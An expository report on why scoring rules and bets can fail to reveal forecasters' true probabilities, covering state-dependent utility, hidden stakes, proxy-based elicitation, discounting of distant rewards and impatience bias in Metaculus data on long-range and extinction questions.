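The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, a statistician whose theory infers people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) retells Aumann's case with a Mr. Smith, whose gravely ill wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so before she decides, his wife asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by letting him bet on the outcome.

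Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die. If he would enjoy each dollar half as much after her death, he will bet like someone who thinks she has a one-in-three chance of dying. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will give up nothing to win money if she dies, so he will bet like someone who is certain she will live.

In other versions of the case, his bets don't fit any set of probabilities. Suppose grief would make him more cautious, so that a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives but only the square root of *x* if she dies. He can bet either on her death, which he thinks 50% likely, or on a 10% event that can happen only if she lives. For a $100 prize he prefers the 10% event (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). For a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). An observer who saw both choices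 would know that something was wrong, but the husband who enjoys money half as much is more troublesome because his bets are consistent with each other and still imply the wrong probability.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome whose wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If money would be worth twice as much to her in that case, a proper scoring rule paid in money gives her a reason to report 18% instead of 10%.

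Insurance decisions don't reveal a person's probability unless the observer knows how much she values money in each outcome. In Tsakas (2023), *Belief identification by proxy*, a woman whose husband is paralysed is indifferent about paying $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies 82%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

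### Shares, jobs and policy hopes

The best report for a forecaster is their true odds multiplied by the value of money to them if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 20% does best to report 33% if money would be worth twice as much to them after the event, and 11% if it would be worth half as much.

Purely financial stakes can have this effect too. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so any event that changes a forecaster's wealth also changes how much the reward is worth to them. In the next table, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, a common assumption in economics, and the reward is small compared with the forecaster's wealth.

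| Forecaster who believes 20% | Value of an extra dollar if the event happens | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has no stake | Unchanged | 20% |
| Would lose half of their savings | Twice as much | 33% |
| Would lose a job and three quarters of their wealth | Four times as much | 50% |
| Owns shares that would double their wealth | Half as much | 11% |

A forecaster who would lose money from an event treats the score as insurance. Reporting a higher probability pays more if the event happens, which is when they will need the money. An investor who would profit from the event has reason to report a low probability, because that pays more if the event doesn't happen and they miss the profit. These incentives can distort the forecasts even of people who are otherwise honest and who neither want nor fear the event.

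A catastrophe such as a war could make money more valuable to a forecaster by leaving them poor, and also less valuable by leaving them bereaved or without shops to spend it in. An organiser who knows that a forecaster has a stake may therefore be unable to tell whether the stated probability is too high or too low.

Some people also care about the bet itself. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task but would still rather bet on herself than take a gamble with a known 70% chance of winning the same prize. An observer would infer that she thinks her chance is at least 70%. A forecaster who has spent a career warning about a danger might enjoy betting on it for similar reasons.

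A forecaster's policy goals distort the stated probability directly, just as a grant that depends on sounding worried does. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 20% but thinks a higher figure would help pass a safety law, and would give up $16 for each percentage point added to the published probability. Under the $1,000 quadratic reward, this forecaster does best by reporting 100%. An opponent of the law has the same reason to report too low a figure, and the scoring rule can't distinguish either of them from a sincere forecaster.

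### Do lotteries or promissory notes work any better?

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; republished as a chapter in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three ways of eliciting a probability. The first is a scoring rule. The second uses lotteries to find the chance *c* at which an expert is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize in a random draw with chance *c*. In the third, the expert prices a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the price divided by that sum is taken as the expert's probability.

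| | Expert values money linearly | Expert is risk-averse, with no other stake | Expert is risk-averse, with a stake in the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | Honest | Honest | Can be distorted |
| Scoring rule | Honest | Honest only as payments shrink toward zero | Can be distorted |
| Promissory note | Honest | Honest only as payments shrink toward zero | Can be distorted |

The lottery has an advantage with risk-averse experts because the prize is the same in both gambles, so only the chance of winning it matters. A stake in the event removes that advantage. If the prize is worth w₁ to the expert when the event happens and w₀ when it does not, an expert who believes *p* is indifferent when:

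p × w₁ = c × [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀]

Solving this for *c* gives the same report that a scoring rule would elicit from that person. An expert who believes 20% and values the prize twice as much after the event is indifferent at *c* = 33%, and one who would not value the prize at all after the event is indifferent at zero. This second expert would also pay nothing for a promissory note, since it pays out only when money is worthless. Switching procedures therefore does not remove the distortion on questions about extinction.

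### Dollars and yen

Even a large, cleverly chosen set of bets cannot separate a person's beliefs from the value they put on money. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used currencies to show why in 1990. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow. A trader thinks the two rates are equally likely and values every dollar the same at either rate.

Suppose a trader who values money in dollars believes the exchange rate is equally likely to be 100 or 150 yen per dollar. The trader will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the rate is 100, so an observer who offers bets in dollars correctly infers a 50% belief. A second observer offers bets in yen and finds that the trader will swap a certain 60 yen for 100 yen paid only if the rate is 100. Both sides of that swap are worth 50 cents to the trader on average, because the 60 yen are worth 60 cents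 at a rate of 100 and 40 cents at a rate of 150, while the 100 yen are worth $1 but arrive only half the time. The second observer assumes that a yen is worth the same to the trader at either rate, and so infers a 60% belief.

Both observers have followed Savage's method and found a consistent set of probabilities. The trader's choices don't show that the dollar is the right unit for measuring value, because another trader who believed 60% and valued every yen equally would make all the same choices.

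A person's choices between bets depend on each outcome's probability multiplied by the value of money in that outcome. Tsakas shows that an analyst can replace the probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and rescale the values so that the predicted choices stay the same. For example, a 20% chance of something worth 1 counts for as much as a 40% chance of something worth 0.5. Even a complete record of what a person would choose therefore isn't enough to determine which probabilities they actually believe.

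According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that someone gives an event a probability above zero if their choices show that they care what they receive when it happens. Decision theorists call an event null if a person is indifferent between all the payments they might receive in it. Savage's theory gives every null event a probability of zero, but Baccelli points out that a person would make the same choices if they thought the event quite possible but would not care about any payment afterwards.

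Baccelli describes a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election. She thinks his victory would be so disastrous for her country that she would not care about any money she received after it. A foreigner who inferred her forecast from her bets would think she was sure he would lose. Extinction is also a null event for nearly everyone, because nobody can spend money after it. Someone who gives it a 30% chance and someone who thinks it impossible will therefore make the same choices between bets that pay out at resolution.

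Tsakas reports that some theorists don't regard any of this as a problem, because they want to predict what a person will choose and any of the equivalent descriptions predicts that equally well. That is reasonable for predicting whether an expert will buy insurance, but a government that consults the expert about a risk to everyone else needs the expert's probability without the expert's own feelings about money.

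### Hedging in the laboratory

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how far people act on financial stakes. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a research budget could buy large incentives. Participants faced 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose from a table of payments based on the quadratic score, without any mention of probability. Each choice corresponded to reporting a probability. The choice equivalent to reporting 20%, for example, paid 1,440 francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it did not. The maximum payment was 4,000 francs, about $9.

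If the event happened, one group also received a bonus of 2,000 francs and another received 8,000. A risk-averse person should then report a lower probability, which moves money to the outcome without a bonus. With the smaller bonus, a report of 25% removes all risk, because it brings 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. The theory predicts that people in this group will overstate the probability of events less likely than 25% and understate the probability of more likely ones. It predicts that people with the larger bonus will understate the probability of every event.

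Participants lowered their reported probabilities, and the larger bonus had more effect. The difference from the control group was clear for most events with a probability above 25%, but the shift was smaller than predicted, and there was no obvious difference for the least likely events. This is only slightly reassuring for catastrophe forecasts, because a report of 3% has little room to fall, and the bonus was a modest sum that left the rest of the participants' lives unchanged.

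Two other groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, at odds that returned double the bet in one group and four times the bet in the other. At the fourfold odds, each franc bet loses one franc if the event doesn't happen and gains three if it does. Raising the reported probability slightly offers a similar trade-off, and at a report of 25% the terms are identical. Above 25%, the bet offers better terms than the score, so a risk-averse person should lower the report and bet more. The theory therefore predicts that, over a range of beliefs, such a person will report exactly 25% and express any further confidence through the size of the bet.

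Participants only partly behaved as predicted. In the fourfold group, their reports matched the true probability at slightly above 40%, instead of the predicted 25%, and did not settle on a single number. Many also bet on unlikely events and held money back on likely ones. But those who bet more on an event tended to misreport its probability more, and both groups reported lower probabilities than the control group for most events with a probability above 60%. Participants seem to have taken a risk on the bet and used the score as insurance against losing it.

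The theory implies that a risk-averse forecaster who can bet without limit in a large market will report the market's odds, which the organiser could have looked up. Armantier and Treich also warn that organisers usually can't see outside stakes, and that a forecaster who has none at first may acquire some later. Stakes such as a pension or a house are typically far larger than any forecasting prize.

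### Can a bigger reward drown out the stake?

In a laboratory, the organiser controls the stakes and can separate them from the forecast. One method is to choose at random whether to pay people for their forecast or for the task that gives them a stake in the outcome, so that they can't use one payment to insure the other. Outside the laboratory, an organiser can't separate the forecast from stakes such as the forecaster's home or marriage. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that methods based on how people trade money between outcomes can't measure beliefs without bias when the stakes are hidden, even if the organiser knows exactly how the person values money and can run several experiments.

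Tsakas summarises ways around hidden stakes proposed by Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999). Karni's method and one of the two by Jaffray and Karni assume that the value of money has limits, so that the pleasure of wealth and the pain of poverty both level off. Under these methods, the stated probability approaches the true belief as the incentives become arbitrarily large. If the hidden stake is a sum of money, large incentives could help because a vast prize would bring the forecaster close to the upper limit and a vast loss close to the lower one. The difference in value between winning and losing would then be about the same however the hidden stake turned out.

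Payments large enough to overwhelm a forecaster's stake are expensive, and Tsakas notes that the alternative is to use hypothetical payments. Risk aversion is another difficulty. When Armantier and Treich multiplied their payments by ten, to a maximum slightly above a new graduate's monthly salary, people's reports moved further from the true probabilities and closer to 50%. Kadane and Winkler's results favour tiny payments, which limit the effect of risk aversion, but Karni's approach works only if the payments are enormous.

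Jaffray and Karni's other method measures the hidden payments a forecaster would receive in each outcome and corrects for them. It suits an investor with undisclosed shares better than a husband whose stake is the grief he would feel. Both methods require money to have value after the event, so neither works for questions about human extinction.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. A decision theorist could ask Mr. Smith how he would bet if everyone knew that the operation had a 50% chance of success. If those hypothetical bets imply a one-in-three chance of failure, money must be worth half as much to him after a failure as after a success, and the theorist can correct his real bets accordingly. This method needs no payment after the event, but nothing rewards him for answering the hypothetical question truthfully. The correction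 fails for extinction because his real and hypothetical bets would both imply a probability of zero, whatever probability he was told to imagine, and the theorist would have to divide zero by zero.

### Hanson's insurance game

The economist Robin Hanson proposed dealing with forecasters' stakes before they receive any evidence, by having them play an insurance game with each other. In the game's equilibrium, each player acts as if a lottery ticket were worth the same whatever happens, and as if everyone had started from the same publicly known probability. The players then receive their evidence, make their forecasts, and earn lottery tickets according to a proper scoring rule.

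Suppose the known starting probability of an event is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a player then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The player does best by reporting odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. The organiser learns the player's evidence, which is often the valuable part, but not the player's private starting opinion. A player who always thought the probability was 60%, and has no new evidence, would report 20%.

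The game also has to take place before anyone knows much, which is difficult with specialists who have studied a risk for years. Insurance moves value from one outcome to another, so it works only if someone in each outcome can use that value. Lottery tickets therefore can't insure a forecaster against extinction, because they would be worthless afterward however they were traded.

### Tsakas's proxy

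Tsakas proposes keeping ordinary bets but changing what they are about. The analyst introduces a proxy, a second event that is related to the outcome but gives the forecaster no reason to care about it once the outcome is known. In the example of the paralysed husband, the proxy is his group in a clinical trial. A fair random draw assigns him a promising drug or a placebo, and his wife knows the odds but not the result.

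In this example with invented numbers, the wife privately thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, the same as without a trial, and a 30% chance on the drug.

1. The analyst asks for the probability that he had the placebo if he recovers, and scores the answer only if he does. Her honest answer is 25%, since 5 of the 20 percentage points of recovery come from the placebo.
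2. The analyst asks the same question for the case where he stays paralysed, and scores that answer only in that case. Her honest answer is 56.25%.
3. The two answers have to average out to the known 50% chance of a placebo. If *r* is her overall probability of recovery, then 0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5, so *r* is 20%.
4. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 10%, the belief the analyst wanted.

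Her feelings about money don't interfere, because each question compares payments within one outcome. If her husband stays paralysed, a dollar may be worth less to her, but equally so whether he had the drug or the placebo. Tsakas assumes that, given his health, she doesn't care which treatment he had, rather than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. This is much more plausible, though it would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects.

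The analyst can use a doctor's competence as the proxy instead of a real trial. In another of Tsakas's examples, someone tells the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise.

A weak proxy makes the calculation sensitive to small errors in the answers. If the wife thought the drug would raise the chance of recovery only from 10% to 12%, her honest answers would be about 45.5% and 50.6%. Overstating the second answer by one percentage point would cost her ten cents under the $1,000 quadratic reward, but it would change the inferred belief from 10% to 23%.

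The proxy is the least demanding of these remedies for the forecaster and the organiser, but it still requires a question to be scored under each outcome. In the version for extinction, one of the questions would be scored only after everyone had died. The other still works and is enough to give a lower limit on the risk.

### A coin toss that gives a lower limit

The following calculation is original to this report and does not come from Tsakas. Suppose a government will toss a fair coin to choose between a risky policy and a safe one. Before the toss, a forecaster states the probability that the toss will select the risky policy. The organiser scores the answer only after the danger has passed, and only if humanity has survived.

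The coin is fair, but the forecaster does best by reporting the probability of the risky policy given survival. Let *r* be the forecaster's probability of extinction under the risky policy and *s* the probability under the safe one. The best report is:

b = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

If the forecaster reports 1/3, then survival must be half as likely under the risky policy as under the safe one. Survival under the safe policy is at most 100% likely, so survival under the risky policy is at most 50% likely. Averaged over the coin toss, the chance of survival is at most 75%, so the forecaster must believe that the whole plan carries an extinction risk of at least 25%.

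For any report *b* up to one half, the same steps give a minimum risk of 1 − 1 / [2(1 − b)].

| Report for the risky policy | Minimum extinction risk under the risky policy | Minimum extinction risk of the whole plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 44.4% |

The forecaster's true estimate of the risk can be much higher than the minimum implied by the report. If the forecaster thinks the safe policy has a 20% risk of extinction, a report of 1/3 implies a 60% risk under the risky policy and 40% overall. If the forecaster thinks both policies carry a 90% risk, the report is 50% and the minimum is zero. The method detects only danger that differs between the policies, because detecting the danger they share would require an answer from the worlds where humanity dies out, which is unavailable.

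It also assumes that survivors value money equally under both policies. If the risky policy would make survivors rich, an extra dollar would matter less to them, and the forecaster would report a lower number for reasons unrelated to extinction. The incentive is also weak for small risks. Rounding 49% up to 50% costs the forecaster about ten cents of a $1,000 reward, but it completely hides a 2% risk.

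No government should randomise a policy that might kill everyone in order to measure the danger, so the method could be used only where chance was already going to decide the policy, at odds everyone knew. The organiser would also have to delay the score until the policy had had time to cause any damage, because a forecaster who expected to be scored right after the toss would report 50%.

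## Does a payment decades away still reward honesty and effort?

Some questions about the far future avoid the problems of extinction and personal stakes. A demographer who forecasts whether the world will have more than ten billion people in 2100 can expect someone to be alive then to check the answer, and probably has no personal stake in it. But the reward is still decades away, and most people value a distant reward less than an immediate one.

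### Discounting

The simplest case is a fixed-date question, which the organiser scores on a set date whatever the answer. Let the discount factor *d* be the value today of one unit of reward received on that date. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *g* expects a reward worth:

d × [p S₁(g) + (1 − p) S₀(g)]

The organiser pays on the same date after either outcome, so *d* shrinks both terms equally and cannot change which report is best, whatever the discount rate. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) uses the same fact for another purpose, in a mechanism that gives later predictions less weight.

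Honest reporting still gives a forecaster the highest expected payment, but the longer the payment is delayed, the less misreporting costs in today's money. The next table uses a discount rate of 5% a year and the $1,000 quadratic reward. Under that reward, reporting a probability 0.1 away from one's true belief lowers the expected payment by $10 before discounting.

| Years until payment | Value today of $1 | Value today of the $10 loss |
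| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | 61 cents | $6.14 |
| 30 | 23 cents | $2.31 |
| 50 | 8.7 cents | 87 cents |
| 75 | 2.6 cents | 26 cents |

The present value of a distant payment depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% a year, a dollar paid in 75 years is worth 23 cents today, but at 10% it is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

A loss of 26 cents is enough to keep a forecaster honest if nothing rewards misreporting. But the rewards for misreporting often come immediately. In the earlier example of an audience that rewards alarming forecasts, each added percentage point was worth $2 in goodwill, and the forecaster did best by overstating the probability by ten points. If the goodwill comes today and the $1,000 reward comes in 30 years, the forecaster does best by overstating it by 43 points. If the reward comes in 75 years, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%.

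An organiser can offset the delay by investing the prize. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $38,800 in 75 years, which is worth $1,000 today to a forecaster who discounts at 5%. If the organiser misjudges the forecaster's discount rate, the incentive is stronger or weaker than intended, but the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly. On open-timing questions, which the organiser scores as soon as the event occurs, the same mistake would mean that honest reporting was no longer best.

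Hoga and Lehmann recommend fixed-date questions for this reason, and their Metaculus data suggest that such questions work well at short range. When forecasters gave fixed-date events a 25% chance, 23.2% of the events happened. But half of the forecasts in their data were for less than 118 days ahead. They warn that if the date is too remote, forecasters may stop caring about the evaluation.

### Death, lost interest and closed platforms

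A forecaster may also never collect the reward. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of being alive in 30 years, a 50% chance of still caring about the prize, and that the organiser has a 50% chance of still existing. If these are independent, the reward has a 15% chance of mattering to her. Together with the discount, this makes each promised dollar worth about 3.5 cents today, so misreporting a probability by 0.1 costs her 35 cents instead of $10.

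Honesty is still the best strategy if the 15% is the same whichever way the question resolves, for the same reason as in Lehmann's example of the ten replication studies. An organiser can use this to save money. Instead of paying $1,000 to check each of 100 forecasts, the organiser can check one at random and multiply its reward by 100, which leaves the average incentive unchanged.

A forecaster has a reason to misreport their belief if the outcome affects their chance of collecting the reward. Take a 40-year-old who believes there is a 10% chance that average life expectancy will exceed 100 by 2080. They expect a 60% chance of being alive in 2080 if it does, but only a 20% chance if it doesn't. The reward is three times as likely to reach them after a "yes", so their best report is 25%. A question about nuclear war biases reports in the opposite direction, because a war could kill the forecaster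 or close the platform.

### When is research worth doing?

Even a tiny reward can be enough to make a forecaster report a sincere belief, because doing so takes no extra time or money. Research does, and the forecaster has to weigh all the time or money spent now against a discounted gain.

Suppose the reward is $50,000 under the quadratic rule, and $100 of research would move the forecaster's estimate by 0.1 up or down. The research then raises the expected payment by $500. At a 5% annual discount rate, that gain is worth $116 today if the payment comes in 30 years, so the research is barely worth doing. If the payment comes in 75 years, the gain is worth $13 and the research isn't worth doing. The break-even point is 33 years, or about 19 years if the forecaster has only a 50% chance of collecting.

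Forecasters therefore stop putting in effort before they stop being honest. Their first guess is still sincere, but it is poorly informed. The organiser can't detect the lack of effort from the number alone, because a quick guess of 20% looks the same as a 20% that took a month to work out.

When research can be done in small steps, the amount done falls more gradually as the reward shrinks. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, describes a weather forecaster who can pay to simulate the next day repeatedly and stops when another simulation would cost more than it adds to the expected payment. The first few simulations are the most valuable, and doubling the number run cuts the value of the next one to about a quarter. Cutting the reward to a quarter therefore halves the amount of research instead of ending it.

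This model replaces the coin flips in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* with simulations, and its formulas can also show the effect of a delay. The next table assumes a true probability of 50%, a cost of one cent per simulation and the $1,000 quadratic reward.

| Payment arrives | Simulations worth running | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 158 | 3.2 percentage points |
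| In 30 years | 76 | 4.6 percentage points |
| In 75 years | 25 | 7.9 percentage points |

A delay of 75 years cuts the research by 84% and makes the average error 2.5 times as large. This effect is milder than the $100 example suggests, but the calculation assumes that the forecaster can buy useful evidence one cent at a time. Much of the work on a question about 2100, such as learning enough biology to judge the risk of a pandemic, doesn't help until a large amount of it is done.

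### Can a better scoring rule buy more research?

Some proper scoring rules reward research more than others for the same money. In the simulation model, the average forecast error is about 9% smaller under the best possible rule than under the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic rule is almost as good. At a 5% discount rate, switching from the quadratic rule to the best one helps about as much as bringing the payment forward by eight years.

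The choice of rule matters far more when the research is a single task that the forecaster either does or skips. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) look for the rule that would make the most demanding task of this kind worthwhile, given fixed limits on the payments. For a yes-or-no question, that rule offers a choice between two bets, and forecasters take one if the research raises their probability and the other if it lowers it. Earlier work found that a rule of this form is best for risk-neutral forecasters, and Liu and Saona show that it is also best for a standard type of risk-averse forecaster, with different payments.

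Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and research will move the estimate to either 40% or 60%. The organiser pays $1,000 if the outcome the forecaster ranked likelier happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster expects $500 without the research and $600 with it, a gain of $100, compared with $10 under the quadratic rule. Raising the payment to $50,000 raises the gain to $5,000, which is worth $129 today even after a 75-year delay. The $100 of research is then worth doing, but only if the forecaster is fairly sure of collecting, because a one-in-four chance of never being paid would reduce today's value of the gain to $97.

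This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it rewards better research but gives the forecaster no reason to report their exact probability. It also gives little reason to keep researching once the answer seems clear, because someone who has reached 80% gains from further work only if it might bring them below 50%. The rule would suit an organiser who needs to know whether a risk exceeds some threshold better than one who needs the probability itself.

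### Do incentives buy effort in practice?

There is some evidence that payment for accuracy encourages effort on questions that resolve soon. Lehmann reviews a randomised trial in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. Ezra Karger, who ran the trial with colleagues, describes the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). People paid under a proper scoring rule were more accurate than people simply asked for their opinion. Neither group had an obvious reason to lie, so the difference probably came from effort. But the questions resolved soon, so the trial did not test whether a payment in 2100 would have had any effect.

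Karger also helped run the 2022 tournament on long-term risks. The organisers held money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts, but offered none for accurate forecasts about 2100. As Karger says in the interview, it is hard to make people care about $10 on a question that far away. At a 5% discount rate, $10 in 2100 was worth about 22 cents to a participant in 2022.

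Even over the tournament's four months, about 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring whether discussion changed people's minds, because the experts who left might have changed theirs. He worries less about the final averages, since the people who stayed barely changed their first answers.

Participants' accounts suggest that boredom and overload mattered more than the distant resolution dates. One wrote online that they had thought hard about the first round, but lost interest when nobody in their group discussed anything, and asked to withdraw. They had also found it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for dozens of similar questions. Another recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. One other participant said that people were putting in less effort by the time superforecasters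 and experts began exchanging views, but thought this was only a minor reason why the two sides failed to agree.

A biology expert who took part wrote that they had little to contribute on questions about artificial intelligence, so they just went with what everyone else was predicting. This was reasonable and honest, but an organiser who counts that answer as one more expert opinion will overestimate how much independent thought went into the average.

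Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He now thinks the tournament should have asked fewer questions. For a later study of nuclear risk, he and his colleagues surveyed 100 experts instead of asking them to spend months on an online platform.

### Can reputation or interest replace the money?

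Many people forecast for little or no money, so the calculations above may leave out their main reasons for doing it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect forecasters to work in proportion to everything they gain from finding the right answer, including the satisfaction of helping to reduce a risk. In the $100 example, the discounted payment after 75 years covers $13 of the cost, so the forecaster will still do the research if the work itself is worth at least $87 to them.

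Some psychologists argue that paying people can weaken their own interest in a task. If they are right, a small, distant prize might do more harm than good. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think this happens only in narrow circumstances, such as when the payment makes the task seem unpleasant or immoral. They believe a reward can strengthen people's interest if it recognises an achievement, as the title "superforecaster" does.

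The dropout figures fit this view, since superforecasters already thought of themselves as forecasters, whereas the experts had other careers. The institute's follow-up project on artificial intelligence also shows that some people will work hard on a question about 2100. It included 11 people worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant about 30.

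The extra work barely changed either side's median forecast. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 2100, while the median worried participant gave 25%. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody yet knows whether the work made either group more accurate.

Reputation is a less dependable substitute for money than interest in the subject is. Forecasters can't earn a reputation for being right about 2100 until 2100, and they discount that reward just as they discount cash. Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus users responded to the timing of rewards even though most of their forecasts earned only points. A forecaster can also build a reputation now through accurate short-range forecasts, but this mainly rewards care on short-range questions. Forecasters can see which questions resolve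 next year and put their effort into those instead of the ones that resolve in 2100.

Forecasters can earn immediate credit for a distant forecast if readers admire the reasoning behind it. That gives them a reason to do research, but also to favour whatever conclusion those readers find impressive. Relying on forecasters' interest in the subject creates a similar problem. The people most willing to work unpaid for months on questions about human extinction probably include many who already think it is a serious danger, so an organiser who depends on volunteers may get careful answers from an unrepresentative group.

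## Why do forecasters rewarded on resolution predict events too early?

A long delay makes honesty less valuable on a fixed-date question, but it changes which forecast is best to report only on an open-timing question. Suppose a geologist forecasts whether a huge volcanic eruption will happen in the next 20 years. An eruption could confirm a "yes" next month, but nobody can confirm a "no" until the 20 years are over. If the organiser pays as soon as the answer is known, an impatient geologist will care more about the score for "yes", and so has a reason to overstate the probability of an eruption.

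At least one successful forecaster has reasoned this way in public. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a comment from someone in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a platform that a Georgetown University research centre set up for policy questions. The comment was about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before late January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, but a "no" was probably five years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

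### A best-of-three series

Hoga and Lehmann explain the distortion with an example in which Alice and Bob play a series until one of them has won two games. Alice has won the first game. A forecaster states the probability that she will win the series, and the organiser pays as soon as it ends. Alice could win in game two or game three, but Bob could only win in game three, so a payment after game two always means that Alice has won.

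Let *p* be the probability that Alice wins the series and *e* the probability that she wins it in game two. A reward after game two is worth 1 + *r* times as much to the forecaster as the same reward after game three. Under the quadratic score, the best report is:

g = (p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

If the players are evenly matched, *e* is 50% and *p* is 75%. A forecaster who values the earlier payment 10% more than the later one does best to report 76.2%, and one who values it twice as much does best to report 83.3%. Honest reporting is best only if the forecaster is perfectly patient or Alice has no chance of winning early.

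The distortion reverses if the question is whether Bob will win, because Bob can lose early but can't win early. The forecaster who values early payment 10% more should then report 23.8% instead of 25%. Some questions can resolve early in either direction. For example, a named candidate for chief executive might get the job, die or be passed over at any time, so the organiser can't easily tell whether impatience will raise or lower the forecast.

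### Forecasting the date

Organisers often want the probability that an event will happen by each date, such as 2030 or 2040. They commonly score these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. For each date, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the truth (1 if the event has happened by then, 0 if not), and the score is the sum of these penalties over all dates. Once the event happens, the truth is known for every later date too, so the organiser can calculate the score and pay immediately.

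Let F(t) be the forecaster's actual probability that the event happens by date *t*, and let d(T) be the value today of a reward that arrives when the question resolves, at time T. Hoga and Lehmann prove that the best report is:

G(t) = F(t) × [average d(T) if the event happens by t] / [average d(T) overall]

Earlier rewards keep more of their value, so the first average is at least as large as the second. The best report is therefore never below the honest one. This holds for any discounting in which a later reward is never worth more than an earlier one. In the limit of extreme impatience, the forecaster does best by putting all the probability on the first moment the event could happen.

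Suppose an event is certain to happen within 30 years and is equally likely at any time, so it has a 50% chance of happening by year 15. At a 5% discount rate, a dollar paid at a random time in the first 15 years is worth about 70 cents today, compared with 33 cents for one paid in the last 15. Because the reward is worth 2.1 times as much if the event happens in the first half, a forecaster paid on resolution does best by reporting a 68% chance that it happens by year 15, instead of the true 50%.

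| Event happens by | Honest probability | Best report at 2% a year | Best report at 5% a year | Best report at 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 5 | 17% | 21% | 28% | 41% |
| Year 10 | 33% | 40% | 51% | 67% |
| Year 15 | 50% | 57% | 68% | 82% |
| Year 20 | 67% | 73% | 81% | 91% |
| Year 25 | 83% | 87% | 92% | 97% |

At 5% a year, the forecast reaches 50% just before year 10, so a reader who uses that date as the central estimate will expect the event about five years too soon.

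Impatience also makes forecasters overstate the chance that the event will happen at all. If the event has only a 50% chance of happening within the 30 years, again spread evenly, a forecaster who discounts at 5% does best to report 70%. If the chance is 20%, the best report is 37%.

### What did Metaculus forecasters do?

Impatience should distort forecasters' answers to open-timing questions but not to fixed-date questions. Hoga and Lehmann tested this with 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had to resolve by August 2024, which they sorted by hand. They classed 775 as fixed-date questions, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were open-timing questions on which only a "yes" could come early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. On 197 others, only a "no"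 could come early. They excluded the remaining 235 as ambiguous.

People choose which questions to answer, so the two kinds of question might attract different forecasters. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each forecaster's results on one kind with the same person's results on the other. Their comparison covered 202 people who had each answered at least 40 questions of each kind and who had together made 215,581 forecasts.

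The questions' subjects differed too. Elections accounted for 25% of the fixed-date forecasts but 3% of the open-timing ones, while Russia accounted for 1% of the fixed-date forecasts and 10% of the open-timing ones. Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to be open-timing. They then gave more weight to forecasts on questions that were unusual for their topic, such as fixed-date questions about geopolitics, until the two groups covered similar subjects.

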